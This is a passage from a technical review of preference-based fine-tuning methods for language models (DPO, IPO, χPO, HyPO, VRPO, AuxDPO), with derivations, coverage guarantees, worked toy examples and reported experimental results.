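Song and colleagues tested HyPO on Reddit summaries, with three runs of each method. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the human-written ones 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and the KL divergence was 49 for HyPO and 69 for DPO. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 46.4% for HyPO and 42.2% for DPO. HyPO took four to five hours to train, while DPO took one to two. HyPO still did worse than published PPO results, so controlling the divergence explains only part of PPO's advantage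 on this task. They suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

Shared features can also help DPO when responses are missing from the data. In one simulation, Song and colleagues described 100 responses with 16 features and compared only the first 50 with one another. Both DPO and two-stage training made the best response more likely, although it was not among those 50. In a version without the features, comparisons gave no information about other responses. DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but regardless of their quality.

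### A stronger penalty for direct methods

Even local coverage is a demanding condition, because a small KL divergence does not prevent a large change in one response's probability. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad answer 0.01% of the time and otherwise gives answers that are one point better. The reward model wrongly scores the bad answer 1.36 points above the others. The trained policy gives the bad answer 0.04% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1 its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 9, so the penalty is 0.9 points, less than the policy gains in estimated reward.

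Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether over-optimisation happens because the comparisons contain too little information or because algorithms use them badly. They argue that the algorithms are at least partly to blame, because the KL penalty is too weak. They measure a policy's coverage by

C^π = E_π[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

the average factor by which the policy has raised the probability of the responses it gives. For the policy that gives the bad answer 99% of the time, this is nearly 10,000. The chi-squared divergence is C^π − 1, so it grows in proportion to the factor, while the KL divergence grows only with its logarithm.

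Their algorithm, χPO, builds this stronger penalty into DPO. Write z for the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). With a KL penalty, the best policy satisfies r̂ = β log z plus a constant, which is where DPO's implicit reward comes from. Adding half the chi-squared divergence to the penalty changes this to

r̂ = β(z + log z) plus a constant.

χPO uses β(z + log z) as the implicit reward and otherwise keeps DPO's loss, so the change takes one line of code. In the example, the stronger penalty lowers the bad answer's share at β = 0.1 from 99% to 0.12%. This works as pessimism because the answers that the reference policy rarely gives are also the ones for which the data contain least evidence. Nobody has to calculate a confidence bound.

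Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, given enough comparisons, and that it is never much worse than the reference policy. They also prove that adding an imitation loss to DPO, a popular alternative, does not give this guarantee unless the set of possible policies has a convexity property that language models lack. Their guarantee for χPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model. They show that, for more general preferences, no method can succeed with single-policy coverage alone.

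The stronger penalty also holds back rare but excellent answers, and useful training may need large changes in probability. For any policy, C^π is at least the exponential of its KL divergence. The smallest average divergence in Song and colleagues' summarisation runs was 27, which puts C^π above 500 billion. They had about 93,000 comparisons, so a guarantee that needs more data as C^π grows would not apply to such a policy. Features that responses share may make the effective coverage much better, but C^π does not account for them.

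### When the plain estimate is enough

Wu and colleagues' 1/ε guarantee needs no correction for uncertainty, which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' conclusion. However, Wu and colleagues require the data to cover the reference policy, which they call single-policy coverage, while Zhu and colleagues' guarantee requires it to cover the best policy.

The four-answer example can satisfy both results. Suppose the comparisons came from the reference policy, which gives each of the two answers with an invented source 49.99% of the time and each of the other two 0.01%. The fitted scores are as wrong as before, but at β = 1 the penalised loss is only about 0.0004. Underrating the two rare answers makes little difference because even the best penalised policy gives them only about 0.05% of the time, compared with about 0.005% for the trained policy.

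Both policies have a mean true reward of about −0.95, more than one point below the best answer. Zhu and colleagues compare the policy with one that always gives the best answer, so they count the whole gap as a loss. Wu and colleagues count almost none of it, because they use the best policy under the same KL penalty as their comparison, and that policy also stays close to the reference.

With a smaller β, training can make rarer answers common, and Wu and colleagues' guarantee requires more comparisons. In the limit where β falls to zero, the policy always picks the top-scoring answer, as Zhu and colleagues' does, and Wu and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds.

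| Method | Loss measured on | What the data must cover | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic estimate (Zhu and colleagues) | True reward | The best policy | Linear rewards |
| DPO (Song and colleagues) | Penalised objective | Every possible response | Accurate implicit rewards on the data |
| Two-stage training (Song and colleagues) | Penalised objective | All policies within a KL limit | Limited scores |
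| χPO (Huang and colleagues) | True reward | The policy used for comparison | Bradley-Terry preferences |
| Plain fitted scores with a KL penalty (Wu and colleagues) | Penalised objective | The reference policy | Scores between 0 and 1 |

The results therefore don't conflict. Song and colleagues' theorem is also compatible with Wu and colleagues', because both limit the fitted scores. Wu and colleagues' guarantee would apply to DPO only if DPO's implicit rewards stayed within the same limits, and the ordinary DPO loss doesn't keep them there.

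For a developer, the most important of these conditions may be where the comparisons came from. If the reference policy wrote the compared responses and β is large relative to the range of scores, the plain estimate is probably adequate for the penalised objective. Many developers instead use public comparisons between other models' answers, as in the PRISM example of Flan-T5-XXL and GPT-4. Those answers may be quite unlike what the reference policy writes. If so, Wu and colleagues' theorem gives only a weak guarantee, even when β is large.

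## Direct preference optimisation: removing the reward model

The guarantees for two-stage training assume that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the fitted scores. InstructGPT's run probably stopped well short of that policy, and PPO adds noise and a value function that developers also have to train. DPO avoids reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues saw that the formula for the best policy can be inverted, so any policy determines the rewards for which it would be the best one. Developers can then adjust the policy directly to fit those rewards to the comparisons.

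### Deriving the loss

Start from the closed-form policy for a reward r:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by π_ref and taking logarithms gives

log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is still too large a sum to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the margin between two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels it:

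r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

The two terms on the right are the implicit rewards, h(x, y_w) and h(x, y_l). The probability that an annotator prefers y_w is then σ(h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)), and maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)), summing over the n comparisons.

This is the reward model's loss with h in place of r̂. Each term needs only four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and under the frozen reference policy. The policy generates no text during training.

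Using h does not restrict the rewards that DPO can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be put in the form of h by adding a constant to all of each prompt's scores, and that only one choice of constants does this, the one that makes Z(x) = 1. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the true rewards are 1, 0 and −1 and log Z is 0.54. Subtracting log Z from each reward gives 0.46, −0.54 and −1.54, which are the log-ratios of the best policy to the reference policy. The margins between successive answers are both still 1.

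### What a training step raises and lowers

Each step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which is

β·E[σ(h(x, y_l) − h(x, y_w))·(∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x))],

where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to the parameters. The second bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front sets the size of the push. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.27 once the margin is 1 in the right direction, and rises to 0.73 if it is 1 in the wrong direction.

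When annotators split 73 to 27 on a pair, the opposing gradients from their labels cancel at a margin of 1, the same margin that the reward model fits.

The weight also keeps training stable. Rafailov and colleagues tried raising the log-probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones without the weight. On Reddit posts, this produced summaries that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

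Even with the weight, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that both responses can lose probability while their ratio improves. For example, suppose the reference policy gives each response 10% of the time, and the trained policy gives the preferred one 5% of the time and the rejected one 1%. The odds in favour of the preferred response have risen from 1:1 to 5:1, as intended, but it is half as common as before, and 14% of the probability has gone to other responses. The preferred response can also remain less likely than the rejected one. If the reference policy gave the rejected response 20 times as often, a fivefold improvement in the odds would still leave the rejected response four times as likely.

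### Errors that disappear and errors that remain

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward network, so it avoids that network's approximation error. The policy network has to represent the margins instead, and the next section covers cases where it can't.

DPO also avoids the errors of imperfect reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues attribute some of PPO's instability to the term β log Z(x). Subtracting this term from every score would leave the best policy unchanged, but without a baseline like this, the estimated gradients can vary so much that training becomes unstable. PPO users either train a value function to estimate the baseline, which can be difficult, or subtract the score of one human-written answer, which is a rough substitute. DPO doesn't need a baseline because the term cancels out.

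DPO still learns from errors in the comparisons. It fits C's two lucky wins in the three-answer example just as the reward model did, and it would also have learned from the InstructGPT labels that favoured hedging. It still uses the Bradley-Terry model to calculate preference probabilities. Zhao describes direct methods as moving the proxy for human preference elsewhere. In DPO, that proxy is the policy's own log-ratio.

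DPO also accepts fewer kinds of feedback, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as its main downside. DPO learns only from preference data, while policy-gradient methods such as PPO can use any reward, including one computed by a program that checks answers.

### When both methods give the same policy

DPO and two-stage training gave the same policy in the three-answer example. They do so whenever the policy can be any distribution over responses, both methods use the same β and reference policy, and optimisation is exact. This is because both methods minimise the same function of the margins, and each set of margins corresponds to exactly one policy.

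Rafailov and colleagues derived this match by assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the assumption is unnecessary. As long as some finite set of scores minimises the loss, the two methods give the same policy whatever people's preferences are, so they share any error that comes from the Bradley-Terry model being wrong.

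### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 experiments used models that are small by current standards. The first task was to continue a real film review positively from its first two to eight tokens, with a sentiment classifier serving as the true reward. The team fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to label all six pairs from each opening, giving 150,000 comparisons. They then trained models with several methods at different strengths, 22 runs in total, and measured the true reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps.

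DPO achieved the highest true reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat PPO that used a learned reward model, which the team initialised from GPT-2-large and trained for three passes through the comparisons. It also beat PPO that used the classifier itself as the reward, even after the team tuned PPO's settings and normalised its rewards.

The second comparison is more informative because errors in a reward model cannot explain it. A policy that exactly maximised the penalised objective with the true reward would have the highest possible reward for its KL divergence, so DPO could not have beaten it. PPO must therefore have failed to fully maximise that objective, at least with the settings the team tried. The experiment is good evidence that DPO avoids this problem, but it provides little evidence on whether a separate reward model helps or hurts.

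For summarisation, the team used Reddit posts and the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57% at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice more random, PPO could do as badly as the original GPT-J, while DPO's win rate fell much less. The team had barely tuned DPO's β. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO 26%.

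DPO's lead on Reddit posts depended partly on the judge. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries, it preferred DPO's 47% of the time if asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% if also asked to consider conciseness. People preferred DPO's 58% of the time. The team used the prompt that mentioned conciseness for its main results because, with the other prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

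It's hard to tell how strong the PPO baseline was, because the description of the experiments doesn't include either reward model's accuracy. There are some signs that it was weak. Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter PPO policy had beaten human-written summaries 61% of the time, although people judged those comparisons. In a third experiment, on dialogue, the team could not find a prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model did better than an untuned 2.8-billion-parameter model. They instead used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. These results showed that DPO was a practical alternative to the PPO implementations then available. A separate section covers later comparisons with stronger PPO baselines.

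### When one response always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object that DPO can ignore the KL penalty. If annotators always prefer y to y′, the best-fitting margin is infinite, so the best policy never produces y′, no matter how large β is.

Unanimous labels are common in small samples even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time. Most preference data has only one annotator per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. If a response loses its only comparison, that single vote makes its best-fitting probability zero.

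The cause is the log-odds scale, on which an increase from 50% to 73% agreement counts as much as one from 99% to 99.6%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the result with three answers, comparing each pair once. Answer a beat b and c, and b beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave answer a almost all the probability at every β they tried.

Two-stage training has the same infinite optimum, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models don't reach it in practice. Developers regularise them, so their margins stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO loses this accidental protection because it removes the reward model.

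How much protection this gives depends on β. If a reward model stops at a margin of 3 for a unanimous pair, the exact second-stage policy favours the winner by 20 to 1 at β = 1, but by about 10 trillion to 1 at β = 0.1. DPO can also underfit, because reaching the same margin at β = 0.1 requires moving the log-odds between the responses by 30, while the weight on the pair shrinks to 0.05. In the sentiment experiment, the classifier labelled every pair without randomness, so the best-fitting margins were infinite, yet the trained policies achieved high reward with low KL divergence. The objection correctly describes DPO's exact optimum, but a three-answer demonstration can't show how close a language model gets to that optimum.

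### IPO and its target margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy, called IPO, replaces the log-odds with a reward that can't become infinite. A response's reward is its average chance of beating a response drawn from the same source as the comparisons, which lies between 0 and 1. They derive a loss that needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning:

L = (1/n) Σ [log(π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)) − log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) − 1/(2β)]².

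For every pair, the loss is lowest when training has moved the log-odds by 1/(2β), which is a margin of one half in implicit reward. Moving further raises the loss, so training on a unanimous pair no longer increases the log-odds without limit. The over-optimisation experiments use a target margin of 1, which is the same loss with β halved.

If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and the first is always preferred, DPO's best policy gives the first 100% of the time, whether β is 10, 1 or 0.1. IPO's best policy gives it 51% of the time at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1.

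IPO also shifts the policy less when annotators disagree. If 73% prefer the first response, the opposing labels average out to a shift of 0.23/β. At β = 0.1, the policy favours that response by 10 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 under DPO. But much of this difference comes from IPO's smaller reward scale, and a larger β would have a similar effect in DPO. IPO's distinctive advantage is on unanimous pairs, where no β is large enough to limit DPO's shift.

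Like DPO, IPO controls only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that this does not keep each probability close to its value under the reference policy. IPO can therefore still move probability to responses outside the comparisons, as it did in the earlier toy problem.

### When the Bradley-Terry model is false

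Collecting more labels makes false unanimity rarer, but it doesn't help if preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example where most annotators choose correctly on every pair but the fitted scores rank the answers wrongly.

Three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a correct choice equal the true margin multiplied by an attention factor, which is small when the difference is hard to notice. The table uses one of the scales for which Xing reports the reversal. Annotators compare each pair equally often. The last column gives the best Bradley-Terry fit with unlimited data.

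| Pair | True margin | Attention | Log-odds of a correct choice | Correct choices | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | −0.12 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.98 |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.11 |

The fit ranks B above A, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the best-fitting scores rank answers by their total wins. A's win rates against the other two add up to 1.20, while B's add up to 1.28 because B beats C so often. A has a larger advantage over C than B does, but annotators miss much of it.

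Both DPO and two-stage training produce this ranking. If the reference policy gives the three answers equally often, the exact policy at β = 0.1 gives B 77% of the time and A 23%. With the true rewards, it would almost always give A. This error is hard to detect from the training loss, because the best scores have an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.57 for the true preference probabilities.

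A larger network would not help either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around any triangle of responses must sum to zero. Here, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, even though the majority preferences contain no cycle. Wills and colleagues measure misfit by averaging the square of this sum over random triples of responses. They prove that no scoring network of any size can reach the lowest possible loss if this average is above zero, provided the true and predicted probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Their analysis separates this misfit from the errors due to small networks and limited data, which developers can reduce.

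IPO does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, but it also puts B first. If an answer compared with itself counts as a tie, A's average chance of winning is 0.566 and B's is 0.594. At β = 0.1, IPO gives B 55% of the time and A 41%, so the error is milder. By IPO's standard, average win rate, B is the right choice. B is wrong only if the goal is to choose what annotators would prefer after careful thought, as Xing assumes.

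Xing also tested the triangle condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes between 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can explain was 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance, and Xing rejects a single score per model at the 1% level. The misfit is small, though, losing roughly 0.001 bits per comparison after a correction for noise, compared with 0.06 in the example above. Counting ties as half a win weakens the result, and pooling votes across people and prompts could have caused the misfit. These scores are for whole models, so the misfit between individual answers to one prompt could be larger or smaller.

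Ordinary comparisons can't show whether a nearly even vote means that two answers are equally good or that the difference is hard to see, but response times may help. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, they took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing therefore suggests that annotation platforms record how long each decision takes, although judging the angle of a bar is much simpler than judging an essay.

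### Reducing variance without removing the misfit

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) keep the Bradley-Terry model and try to make its estimates more stable. A model that fits every pair correctly should give the same answer whichever pairs the dataset contains, but a misspecified model fits some pairs at the expense of others, so its answer depends on the mix of pairs. In Xing's example, enough extra comparisons between A and B would rank A first.

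Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), first trains an auxiliary model to predict the preference between any two responses directly, without giving each a score. Let ℓ be the usual loss for a labelled pair, and let ℓ̄ be the loss for a pair averaged over both possible labels, weighted by the auxiliary model's predictions. The new loss is

L = average of [ℓ − ℓ̄] over the dataset + average of ℓ̄ over fresh pairs sampled from the reference policy.

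If the reference policy also generated the dataset, the two ℓ̄ terms cancel on average, so the target stays the same. In a particular dataset, they correct for an unrepresentative mix of pairs. The change works for both DPO and fitting a reward model.

Ye and colleagues prove that VRPO reduces the variance of the fitted parameters when the model is misspecified and the auxiliary model is accurate enough. They split the expected loss of reward into a part due to misspecification and a part due to random variation. VRPO reduces only the second part, so it would still rank B above A even with unlimited data from Xing's example.

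With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, VRPO's answers were preferred to DPO's by GPT-4o-mini 78% to 81% of the time on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The improvement on Reddit summaries was modest. Ye and colleagues suspect that their reference policy there poorly matched the policy that generated the compared summaries, which would stop the two ℓ̄ terms from cancelling.

Variance reduction may not explain the whole gain. In a test with film reviews, Ye and colleagues used DPO's own fitted rewards as the auxiliary model. Their theory predicts that this version would do about as well as DPO, but it did better. They suspect that DPO had estimated the preference probabilities poorly. The extra responses sampled from the reference policy, which DPO never trains on, may also have helped.

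## What happens when the reward model or the policy is too limited

In Xing's example, no set of scores could match the annotators' choices. A similar misfit can arise even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, because a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses and so can't express every set of margins. The proof that DPO and two-stage training give the same policy assumes that the policy can be any distribution. Without that assumption, the two methods can move the policy in opposite directions, even with unlimited comparisons.

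### A policy with one parameter

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and its probabilities for them are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response a third of the time and has a mean true reward of 2.

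Response 3 is the worst, but this policy can never make it the least likely, because its weight of 1 always lies between e^θ and e^−θ. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely relative to response 3, and response 2 less likely by the same factor. The implicit reward margins are βθ for response 1 over 3, −βθ for response 2 over 3, and 2βθ for response 1 over 2. The true margins are 1, 2 and −1, so matching them would require βθ to equal 1, −2 and −0.5 at the same time.

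Suppose β = 2 and annotators compare only responses 1 and 3. DPO then fits the comparisons perfectly by setting 2θ = 1, so θ = 0.5. The policy now gives the three responses 51%, 19% and 31% of the time, so the best response has become the least likely and the mean true reward has fallen from 2 to 1.88.

With correct rewards, two-stage training chooses the θ that maximises the penalised objective J. Let φ be 1, −1 and 0 for the three responses. Setting the derivative of J to zero gives

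Cov_π(r, φ) = βθ·Var_π(φ),

and solving this numerically gives θ = −0.33. The policy then gives response 2 45% of the time, and the mean true reward rises to 2.13. With correct rewards, an exact second stage can never lower the mean. The reference policy has no penalty, so its J equals its mean reward. The best policy in the class has at least as high a J, and its mean reward is J plus a penalty that can't be negative.

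This comparison is a little unfair to DPO, because comparisons between responses 1 and 3 contain no information about response 2, and a reward model fitted to them could not learn the correct rewards either. A fairer test has annotators compare all three pairs, but some more often than others. With enough comparisons, a reward model that has a free score for each response gets every margin right whatever the proportions. DPO's answer still depends on them, as these results for β = 2 show:

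| Comparisons of 1 with 2 : 2 with 3 : 1 with 3 | θ | Probability of response 2 | Mean true reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 0 : 1 | 0.50 | 19% | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | 0.20 | 27% | 1.94 | 1.91 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.21 | 41% | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| 1 : 0 : 0 | −0.25 | 42% | 2.09 | 2.05 |
| 0 : 1 : 0 | −1.00 | 67% | 2.42 | 1.89 |
| Two-stage training with correct rewards | −0.33 | 45% | 2.13 | 2.06 |

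The annotators' preferences are the same in every row, but changing the choice of pairs moves θ from 0.5 to −1. If pairs 1–2 and 2–3 get equal numbers of comparisons, DPO moves in the wrong direction once pair 1–3 gets more than about 3.65 times as many as each of them. This threshold is the same for every β. The fifth row has the highest mean reward in the table, but its J is below the reference policy's 2.00 because the penalty for moving away from the reference policy exceeds the gain in reward.

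Gopalan and colleagues also ran the 1 : 1 : 10 case, with settings that match β = 1. Both DPO and IPO moved θ in the wrong direction, DPO to 0.40 and IPO only to 0.10.

Equal counts don't guarantee a good result either. Suppose the reference policy has θ = 2, which gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 86.7%, 1.6% and 11.7%. With equal counts and β = 2, DPO raises response 2 to 2.3% but also raises response 3 to 14.0%, and the mean true reward falls from 1.90 to 1.88. Two-stage training with correct rewards would move θ in the opposite direction, making response 1 more likely and raising the mean to 1.92.

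Poor coverage can't explain the original failure. The uniform reference policy produces each of the three responses with probability one third, which satisfies even Song and colleagues' global coverage condition.

### DPO as a projection

Gopalan and colleagues prove a general statement behind the example. Take a pair of responses where annotators prefer the first with probability p, and suppose the policy's implicit rewards predict q. The average loss on that pair is the entropy of p, which the policy cannot change, plus

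d(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

This is the KL divergence between the true and predicted choices, and it is zero only when q = p. With unlimited comparisons, DPO therefore minimises the sum of n·d(p, q) over all pairs, where n is the number of comparisons of each pair. Among the rewards its policy class can express, it finds the one whose predictions are closest to the true preferences by this measure.

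Gopalan and colleagues call this a projection. The true rewards are a point in a space with one dimension for each response, and the rewards that the policy can express form a lower-dimensional surface in that space. If the point lies on the surface, every d can be zero at once and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the counts determine where on the surface DPO ends up.

Fitting a limited reward model is also a projection of this kind, onto the rewards that the model can express. Two-stage training differs from DPO in how it handles a limited policy. Its second stage maximises J, which equals β log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*), so with correct rewards it finds the policy in the class with the smallest KL divergence from π*, the best unrestricted policy. That divergence is an average over the policy's own responses and doesn't depend on the comparison counts. DPO's only fit is to annotators' choices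 on the pairs in the dataset.

For a language model, those pairs are a very uneven sample. A typical dataset compares each response with only one other and leaves out almost all possible responses. Developers could in principle choose the counts so that the projection gives a good result, but they would need to know the true rewards first.

### AuxDPO's extra variables

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified method, AuxDPO, that tries to reach the two-stage policy without a reward model. It relies on an approximation for large β, when the policy stays near the reference. In that case the second stage changes the policy's parameters by about

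(1/β)·F⁻¹·E_ref[r(y)·∇log π_ref(y)],

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the probabilities respond to each parameter. The rewards matter only through the average on the right. If we add some amount δ(y) to each response's reward, and the average of δ(y)·∇log π_ref(y) is zero, the second stage takes the same step as before.

AuxDPO gives every response in the dataset its own trainable δ and lets these variables absorb the part of the preferences that the policy can't express. Its loss is

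−(1/n) Σ log σ(h_w − h_l + δ_w − δ_l) + λ‖(1/2n) Σ [δ_w·∇log π_ref(y_w) + δ_l·∇log π_ref(y_l)]‖²,

where h_w and h_l are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. The second term penalises any δ that would have changed the second stage's step. Developers discard the δ values after training.

In the three-response example, the derivatives of log π_ref are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition is δ₁ = δ₂. The δ values then cancel out of the margin between responses 1 and 2, and the policy alone must produce that margin, which requires 2βθ = −1. At β = 2, this gives θ = −0.25. The margins against response 3 are still wrong, but setting δ₁ and δ₂ to 1.5 above δ₃ corrects both. Every prediction is then exact, so the comparison counts no longer affect the solution.

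The mean true reward is 2.09, close to the 2.13 from two-stage training. The remaining gap comes from the large-β approximation, and it grows as β falls. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5, while the exact second stage gives about −1.0. At β = 10, the two values of θ differ by about 5%.

The theory applies less well to a large network. An 8-billion-parameter model has many more parameters than a dataset has responses, so the gradients for different responses are probably linearly independent. In that case, only δ = 0 satisfies the condition exactly on the dataset. Gopalan and colleagues enforce the condition loosely, one batch at a time, and add a small term that favours larger δ values so that they don't vanish. The δ variables may therefore absorb errors that the policy should correct. If the gradients are independent, the policy can also probably fit nearly any margins on the training pairs,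 so the misfit that AuxDPO is meant to repair may not appear there.

The method still did better than DPO in practice. Gopalan and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, and tested them on the benchmarks RewardBench v2, which contains good and bad answers to varied prompts, and MMLU-Pro, which contains difficult multiple-choice questions. They counted how often a model gave the correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one. The table gives the percentage change from the untrained model.

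| Model | Benchmark | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench v2 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench v2 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 11.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench v2 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO also beat DPO in all six comparisons where the training data came from the benchmark itself, usually by a smaller amount. IPO scored 14.6 for Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro, slightly better than AuxDPO.

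Ranking two given answers is easier than producing one, so Gopalan and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B answer the MMLU-Pro questions itself. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in several subjects, including history (from 38.1% to 32.6%) and law (from 27.3% to 23.6%), while AuxDPO improved both.

In another test, they trained only part of the network, repeating each setting 20 times. AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when they trained only the last block or a small adapter inside it. This is the best evidence that a limited policy is part of DPO's problem, because the test varied how limited the policy was.

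These tables compare AuxDPO only with DPO, IPO and DPOP, a version of DPO that discourages lowering the probability of preferred responses. They don't include a two-stage baseline. The results are good evidence that AuxDPO improves on DPO. But the argument for AuxDPO is that it moves DPO towards the two-stage policy, and the experiments on language models don't test that. AuxDPO also needs more memory, using about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs in the 8-billion-parameter run, compared with about 29 GiB for DPO.

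### Four combinations of limits

In Gopalan and colleagues' example, only the policy is limited. Shi and colleagues consider every combination of an adequate or limited policy with an adequate or limited reward model. A reward model is adequate here if it can represent the true rewards, and a policy if it can represent π*. They assume exact optimisation and unlimited comparisons between responses from the reference policy, and they judge each method by J under the true rewards. They also consider online DPO, which samples new pairs from the current policy during training and gets labels for them.

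| Reward model | Policy | Better method | Does online DPO help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Tie, both reach π* | Same final policy |
| Adequate | Limited | Two-stage, or a tie | Sometimes |
| Limited | Adequate | DPO, or a tie | DPO already reaches π* |
| Limited | Limited | Depends on which rewards each can express | It can beat both |

One small example covers most of the table. Responses 1 and 2 have reward 1, response 3 has reward 0, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 0.1. The best unrestricted policy splits its probability between responses 1 and 2 and achieves J = 0.96.

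**Limited policy.** Suppose the features of response 3 lie exactly halfway between those of responses 1 and 2, which gives the same one-parameter policy as before. Comparisons of 1 with 3 push θ up, comparisons of 2 with 3 push it down equally hard, and the even split between 1 and 2 favours θ = 0. DPO therefore stays at the reference policy, whose J is 0.67, however bad response 3 is. Two-stage training moves θ to about 10 or −10, so the policy gives one of the good responses almost every time. It loses the other good response but avoids the bad one, which raises J to 0.89. If β is above one third, however, the penalty outweighs this gain and both methods stay at the reference policy.

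**Limited reward model.** In this case the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model is linear in those same features. The best fit gives all three responses equal scores, by the same symmetry. The second stage then has nothing to optimise, so it returns the reference policy, with a J of 0.67. DPO does not have this restriction and reaches 0.96.

When the reward model and the policy are both limited but can express exactly the same rewards, the methods again perform equally well. The reward model and DPO's implicit reward are then the same projection, and DPO's policy is already the best in its class for that reward.

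If one class is larger than the other, either method can do better. Shi and colleagues construct a case where a more flexible reward model makes two-stage training worse. The flexible model fits the comparisons better but overestimates the margins, so the policy moves too far. The difference in J is only about five millionths, compared with about 0.22 in a similar case where the flexible reward model helps.

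### When fresh comparisons help DPO

Online DPO can improve on both methods because it changes how much each pair counts in the projection. In another of Shi and colleagues' examples, the three rewards are 24, 12 and 0, β is 1, and the reward model and the policy have the same limits, with θ kept between −2 and 2. Ordinary DPO settles at θ = 0.76 because comparisons of response 2 with response 3 pull θ down. Online DPO samples response 1 more often as training proceeds, so those comparisons become rare and θ rises to its limit of 2. Online DPO reaches a J of 20.3, while ordinary DPO and two-stage training both reach 15.6.

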